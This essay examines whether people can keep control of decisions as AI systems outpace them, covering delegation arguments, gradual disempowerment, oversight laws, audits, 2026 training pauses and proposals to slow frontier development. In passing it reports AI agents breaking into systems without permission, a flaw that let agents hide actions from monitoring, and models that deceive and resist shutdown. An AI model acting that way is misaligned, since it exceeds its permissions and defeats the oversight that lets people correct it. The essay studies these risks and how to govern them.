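In the version of the story that Clark (2025), a cofounder of Anthropic, tells in the newsletter *Import AI 435*, the staff find well-meaning ways to bypass the CEO, until the company has transferred as much of her authority to itself as it can. Nobody has to plot against her, since each workaround saves the company a long wait. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

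Despite her slowness, she still controls the company if the 24 questions that reach her determine where it goes, but she depends on somebody faster to choose them well. Her control also depends on how quickly the world outside the company changes. If the company sells houses to people who take months to choose one, she is no slower than her customers. If its customers and rivals run at the company's speed, a strategy will be the equivalent of fifty days old one day after she approves it.

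Aguirre sets a stricter standard for control than Chin and colleagues do, counting people as in control only if they can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people couldn't meaningfully control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, even if it were perfectly aligned with them, because it would think too fast and too deeply for them.

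Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a CEO is in control if her company reliably does what she wants and follows her when she changes her mind, even if she can't override any of its decisions in time. Both accounts require that she can change the company's goals, but they differ over whether she must also be able to understand and overrule it. Those powers protect her if the company has misunderstood her, so she needs them more when she is less certain that it understands what she wants.

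### When choosing for yourself means choosing worse

A perfectly loyal AI could still leave people with little control over their lives, according to Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*. Joshua Krook, of the University of Antwerp, makes four assumptions:

1. People have free will and autonomy, and nothing can compensate them for losing it.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
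3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it becomes illogical to choose for themselves and get worse results.
4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will resist human ones.

Krook compares the outcome to placing the whole human race, for its own good, under a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over the affairs of someone who can't look after their own interests. People could submit, or insist on deciding for themselves and do worse. Without practice, they would also lose the skill of making decisions, so the gap between the AI's choices and their own would grow.

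The third assumption depends on what counts as a worse result. Someone who picks her own career may earn less than she would have in one an AI picked, and still prefer the life she chose. Choosing for herself is illogical only if she cares about nothing except the outcome. Taking good advice also differs from living under a conservatorship, because a person can't dismiss a guardian the way she can ignore an adviser. Krook's argument therefore needs the fourth assumption to explain how people would be coerced into following an AI's advice. Coercion could happen without any new law, for example if insurers charged more to people who ignored an AI's medical advice.

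Krook defends the first assumption with the example of American slave owners, who claimed that their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people deprived of freedom can't be truly happy. But Douglass was correcting a falsehood about people held by force. His reply is little evidence about someone who hands her decisions to an AI, really is content and could take them back at any time.

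### Institutions that need people

People's power to take decisions back may depend on their being needed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people partly because they couldn't run without them. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers.

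Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay for it mainly because somebody else needs her work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. If AI did the work, wages would no longer provide most of the money people spend. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented.

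Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Growth would be fast, and most people might think things were going well. In their harsher outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

People who do no paid work offer a partial test of this argument. Pensioners in democracies still have power because they vote, own property and have relatives who work. Countries that live on oil revenue offer another partial test, although political scientists disagree about how much oil itself weakens democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. These cases suggest that rights can outlast the bargaining power that helped people win them. But pensioners and Norwegians live in societies that still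 depend on human work. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen a society without this dependence, which makes its importance hard to judge.

### The case that people still steer

So far, owning superior software has mostly made people more powerful. Trading firms run programs that no person can keep up with, and the owners remain in charge and collect the profits. By Chin and colleagues' definition, an AI system that reliably pursued its owner's aims would extend her control, because she could achieve goals she couldn't before. For example, the head of a small charity might have a thousand AI agents look for families who are entitled to help but have never claimed it. She would make a smaller share of the charity's decisions but achieve much more of what she wants.

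People could also delegate the details and keep the large choices. The newsletter Understanding AI predicts that AI systems will make tactical decisions on the battlefield, as Waymo's cars already make second-by-second driving decisions. It says higher-level choices, such as what kinds of targets to attack, are "likely to remain firmly under the control of generals". It also says people often give better feedback once they see a concrete proposal. For example, a CEO may look at the blueprint for a factory and realise that she forgot to ask for something. If people work out what they want by responding to proposals, they have to stay involved after they first state their goals.

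A reader of the newsletter objected that this assumes a limit on how intelligent AI can become. The objection is right about choices that people keep only because of their skill. Generals who keep the strategic choices only because they choose better than a machine will lose that justification when a machine catches up. But some choices belong to a person for other reasons. An AI might predict what the CEO wants more accurately than she can describe it, yet the test of its prediction is still whether she agrees when she sees the blueprint.

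It is hard to separate large decisions from small ones, because a decision that seems minor can do serious damage. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people read as mocking the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues recount that the company's investigation traced the slogan to a generative AI tool, which staff had allegedly asked for a rhyming phrase. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval, some without opening the attachments, and somebody added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. Customers boycotted the company, and its chief executive lost his job. Leaders who review only strategic decisions would not have seen the slogan.

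Several defenders of delegation therefore attach conditions to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that people's agency may come to depend less on approving each action than on having real authority to set the systems' objectives and operating limits and to intervene. People would have to remain able to correct, restrict and replace the systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that automation reduces human control over specific decisions and tries to preserve that control over the pivotal ones. AI systems would have to be loyal to people and open with them, as a professional adviser must be, and get their informed consent for important decisions.

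These conditions would resolve much of the worry about the slow CEO, who could leave the details to her company. They help the child heir only if someone can tell whether the manager is meeting them. An adviser's duty of loyalty protects the client partly because a court can examine and understand what the adviser did.

### Whose control?

A few people may keep control while most lose it. Robodebt took decisions away from caseworkers and welfare recipients, but ministers could still stop the scheme. When trading sped up, exchanges and regulators kept control of the rules, which ordinary investors had never controlled. Chin and colleagues therefore insist on asking who is in control and at what level.

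AI could especially strengthen the people at the top. A bank director whose loan officers think a policy is cruel has to persuade or replace them, but AI agents may just carry it out. A ruler who doesn't need human soldiers and officials no longer has to worry that they will refuse an order. Most citizens would then have lost their part in decisions, even though a human still made every important one.

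In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes companies and states racing for the power to decide who gets advanced AI and how it may be used. He doubts that any human institution could reliably control superintelligence, so he expects the winner to lose control too. In *Control Inversion*, he writes that being the first to build it would only determine who brings an uncontrollable power into the world.

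There is a partial trade-off between the two dangers. Better methods of making AI obey its owner would reduce the risk that nobody is in control, but they would also make it easier for a small group to rule without anyone else's cooperation. Even if owners can control their AI, other people may therefore still lose control.

Humanity has never had a single authority or an agreed set of goals. Its direction emerges from billions of people and many institutions. Chin and colleagues think this variety has protected humanity, because people and institutions tended to fail in different ways. That protection would weaken if most governments and firms took advice from a few similar AI models.

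### What experts expect

In 2022 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 experts, including technology developers, business leaders and academics, whether AI systems in 2035 would be designed to let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reports that 56 percent said no and 44 percent said yes. The experts were not a random sample, so these percentages can't be generalized to all experts. Some who answered no may also have expected only that products would have confusing settings.

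In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 percent. It asked others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcomes, and their median answer was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second estimate shouldn't be higher than the first, and the difference suggests that these estimates are unstable.

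The AI Impacts questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, and a sudden takeover with a gradual loss of control, so the answers can't show how many researchers expect people to lose control simply by delegating too much. Both surveys are several years old and predate the AI agents that now do much of the work at some software companies.

### What would make exclusion hard to reverse

Handing over too many decisions is a mistake people can correct if they can take those decisions back. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Chin and colleagues recount that service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and that the chief executive conceded cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. Customers could see the problem, and plenty of people still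 knew how to answer a complaint. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems responsibility in reversible steps, so that an organisation can reduce a system's responsibility if it does worse than what it replaced.

Returning decisions to people takes longer when few of them still know the job. Suppose a bank wants 100 loan officers again, but only five employees remember how to assess a loan application. If each officer can train four others in a year, the bank would have 25 officers after one year and 125 after two. It would need three years if it had only one experienced officer left. If it had none, it would have to relearn the work from old manuals or from the AI system it no longer trusts.

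The bank would also have to stay in business during those years while competing with faster rivals and, as in Critch's story, dealing with automated firms that expect instant answers. If an estate agent's software cancels any sale whose mortgage takes more than a minute to approve, the bank can't return to twenty-minute reviews unless the estate agent changes its software. Thousands of such connections could make it hard for any organisation to stop delegating, even if most regretted it.

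An AI system that resisted being switched off would also make it harder for people to regain control. Aguirre cites strategic deception and resistance to shutdown in existing systems as early evidence of this. But people could remain excluded from decisions even if AI systems didn't resist, because those who profit from the systems may defend the arrangement.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use the wealth they gain from AI to influence laws and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth and make human influence harder to restore. They call the possible result "effectively irreversible". Their mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't show that the loss would be permanent. Tobacco companies spent heavily for decades to defend their product, and many governments restricted it anyway. But those governments answered to voters whose work and taxes they needed.

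## What could keep people in charge of decisions, and at what cost?

Governments still depend on people's work, taxes and votes, so people have the means to protect their part in decisions. Brain implants are unlikely to let people think much faster, but laws can require a person to make certain decisions. People can set the aims and limits and leave individual cases to machines, or use other AI systems to help check the machines' work. Companies and governments can also slow AI down.

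### A human decision required by law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, if the effects are legal or similarly serious. Exceptions apply, such as when the person consents, but even then she can ask for a human to step in and can contest the outcome.

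The word "solely" leaves a way around the rule, because a company can have a clerk sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. But a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges looked at what determined the outcome rather than who signed, and ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They didn't say exactly how much weight is too much, and a lender might try to escape the rule by having its officers overturn a few scores a week.

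Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that judge creditworthiness or eligibility for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, reverse their output and stop them. When a system identifies someone from a distance, such as by their face, two people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. But the article sets no minimum time per case, so a bank that gives a loan officer twelve seconds could claim to comply, although a regulator could reply that effective oversight is impossible at that speed.

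These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If the length of tasks AI agents can finish keeps doubling about every four months, it will grow sixteenfold during the shorter delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree.

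California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2027, addresses nominal review more directly. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. A manager must support the system's decision with other evidence rather than just approve it, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that this duty applies when an employer relies "primarily" on AI. The employer must then also give the worker a written notice that describes the data used and names a person who can explain the decision.

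An employer could still claim that the AI's output was only one of many factors. A manager who has to find supporting evidence also has less reason to look for evidence in the worker's favour, and AI may have drafted the performance reviews she consults. State officials and local prosecutors will enforce the law. It doesn't protect gig workers, whom legislators dropped from the bill after Newsom vetoed an earlier version (ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026)). On the same day, Newsom signed a separate law that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment (PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*).

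Requiring a human decision takes little staff time when decisions are rare. If a company with 10,000 workers fires or disciplines 500 a year and spends two hours on each case, that takes 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. The bank with 2,400 loan applications a day would need its hundred officers, but rivals under the same law would have to hire too. We can't tell whether the Californian or the AI Act rules improve decisions, because neither set applies yet.

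### Aims, limits and audits

The bank could instead delegate its lending to a machine and have the directors set limits and check a sample of the results. The limits have to stop the machine automatically. The exchange's five-second halt did this in 2010, but Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not.

The audits can be surprisingly cheap. If a share e of decisions is wrong and an auditor properly checks n of them at random, then:

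chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Errors | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

The number of cases an audit must check hardly depends on how many decisions the system makes. An agency with 100,000 claims a year would need more than 8,000 hours to review them all, but only 250 hours to check enough of them to detect an error rate of one in 1,000. With a million claims, the audit would still take only 250 hours. Audits can therefore keep up with a growing number of machine decisions much better than case-by-case review can.

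An audit can reveal a pattern of errors but leaves most of them uncorrected. If nobody samples a wrongly decided file, the claimant still loses her benefit unless she appeals. Audits also come too late for an error so serious that it must never happen even once. Auditors need the right standard, too. If they had checked Robodebt's debts against its own rule, they would have found the arithmetic correct every time. To find the errors, they would have had to compare the debts with people's actual payslips.

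The leading American AI companies have agreed to a version of this remedy. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then tests the safeguards, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems identified. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

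The accord adds no legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that ignores its auditor therefore risks embarrassment but not a fine. The accord leaves open whether some of its terms will become law. For now, Trump said the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

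Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes a closer form of inspection, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. Such access can reveal a lot, as when METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If inspectors can't check the repairs, they still have to rely on the company's account of them.

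### AI that chooses what people see

A person can also review more effectively if another AI system chooses the cases for her. The benefits officer, for example, has 400 claims a day and time to review 96 of them properly. If the system handling the claims gets four wrong and she picks her 96 at random, she will see about one of the errors. If a filter picked 96 claims that included three of the four errors, she would see about three times as many in the same time. The filter could also show her the relevant payslip or rule, so each review goes faster.

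The officer then never sees the fourth error. If the filter uses the same model as the system it checks, or was trained on the same data, it may miss the cases the system gets wrong. A filter from another supplier would help, as long as it makes different mistakes from the system. An explanation can also persuade her of something false, and she may find this hard to notice because the explanation saves her so much reading.

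She can measure the filter's failures by spending some of her time on claims it did not pick. Suppose it now picks 76 claims, which still contain three of the four errors, and she chooses the other 20 at random from the remaining 324. In a working year of 250 days she would check 5,000 claims that the filter had passed, and about 15 of them would be wrong. From those she could learn what kind of claim the filter misses, but the checks would use some of the attention that the filter saved.

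Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best defences against dangerous AI. But OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, people will need better filters and will also find it harder to tell whether those filters work.

### The pauses of 2026

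All these methods try to fit human judgment around fast machines. AI companies could also slow the machines down, and in 2026 two of them did so repeatedly. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents broke into systems they had no permission to use.

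| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October |
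| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that people at AI companies can still stop a training run or a release, even at what OpenAI calls "a real competitive cost".

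The pauses were short, though, and other work continued. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, and Google released Gemini Neon (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). In November, two months after Amodei had called for a slower pace, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

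Outsiders also have trouble checking a voluntary pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its next model. The post also says that the company told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement to them would carry legal risk. That risk makes the delay more likely to be real, but, as the post notes, Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

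### What would people do with more time?

Employees of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers could use "an extra year or two" to learn how to prevent this. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without stopping training altogether, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

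Anthropic's six-week delay is about an eighth of the shorter period he mentions. The company also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He hopes this would prevent AI systems from building their own successors without people. Safety work would be exempt, so someone would have to decide which research qualifies.

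As Amdahl's law implies, a fixed wait matters more as the rest of the work gets faster. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build each model with the help of the last one. A 14-day wait adds 8 percent to that, and a 90-day wait adds 50 percent. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the waits add 47 and 300 percent. These are upper limits, because staff can keep working with the older model. But if each model has to help build the next, the company can produce only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait and up to 26 with a 14-day wait, however fast the machines become.

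Slowing down also delays whatever good the models would do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. And extra time doesn't put people in charge by itself. If they spend the 90 days reading summaries that a model wrote about its own safety, they will depend on the model about as much at the end as they did at the start.

### Who has to slow down?

A company that waits alone is like the bank that reviews its loans while its rival delegates. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor and the newsletter *Transformer* reported. The 14-day wait doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it's a much smaller step than a full pause, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*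 notes that Amodei presents it as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

Competitors could agree to slow down together, although Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal. They would also need a common measure of progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they could monitor AI systems better.

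Perplexity is easy to calculate but may not reflect how dangerous a model is. Models learn much of their skill as agents in later training, which can make them more capable without improving their predictions of ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal also left open exactly what the safety milestone would be and who would verify it. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get all the leading developers to agree.

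In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) therefore proposes a law requiring risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, as well as the waiting period. According to Diario TI, regulators could block a release, a training run or even a company's internal use of a model if the risk were unacceptable. They could also hold back models that passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety, but the essay doesn't propose specific levels. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that doesn't comply could endanger everybody.

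The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei wants Anthropic to stay near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that this also pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Anthropic could answer that others would build the technology anyway, but that answer is weaker if they are hurrying partly because of Anthropic's progress.

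President Trump opposes slowing AI development. He said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, on the day of the accord, vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press and CBS News reported. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises his terms to the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. China is another obstacle because an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes talking to China about safety while denying it advanced chips, which would let American companies wait without losing their lead. These two aims may conflict, because China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

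By early December 2026, the companies were still deciding for themselves when to pause and resume. This keeps a few executives in charge but gives the public almost no part in the decisions.

### Three decisions

Which remedy fits depends on how long a decision can wait, how many there are, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

| Decision | Time available | Can people undo a mistake? | Best fit |
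|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down an incoming missile | Seconds | No | Limits set in advance |
| Refusing a benefit | Days | Usually, if someone notices | A human decision, plus audits |
| Training a new frontier model | Months | Perhaps not | A required wait and outside inspection |

A ship's crew with 14 seconds to respond can't study each missile alarm, and the enemy won't slow down. People should decide beforehand when the automatic mode may be on, what counts as a threat and where friendly aircraft fly. They should also train with the system enough to know what their orders will make it do. Using the automatic mode will sometimes kill people whom a slower decision would have spared, as the Patriot did, but waiting for approval could get the whole crew killed.

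An alarm about a nuclear attack is different because the response is retaliation, not interception. No leader should let a machine retaliate, since a false alarm could start a nuclear war. A country can give its leader more than ten minutes to decide by keeping some weapons where a first strike can't destroy them, such as on submarines. She can then wait to see whether the missiles are real. Submarines are expensive, but a promise of human control wouldn't give her that time.

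Benefits claims are numerous, and a claimant can usually wait a few days. Most of the 400 claims in a day may be plainly valid, and the system can approve those by itself, because an overpayment costs the state some money while a wrong refusal can make somebody lose her home. If the system recommends refusing 40, the officer can spend five minutes on each, check 20 randomly chosen approvals, and still have three hours left to telephone claimants. The law should give her the power to overrule the system and forbid the agency from setting her quota so high that she has no time to use that power. If proposed refusals rise to 200 a day in hard times, the agency will have to hire more officers or make people wait.

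A company decides to train a new frontier model only a few times a year, so human review would cost little even if dozens of people spent three months on each decision. The main drawback is the delay, which rivals may use to catch up. A company also bears only part of the harm if its model escapes control, so some of the people who approve the training should come from outside the company. The best safeguard for this decision would be a required wait for every developer, with inspectors inside each company. Until governments require a wait, a cautious company risks falling behind if it waits longer than its lead lasts.
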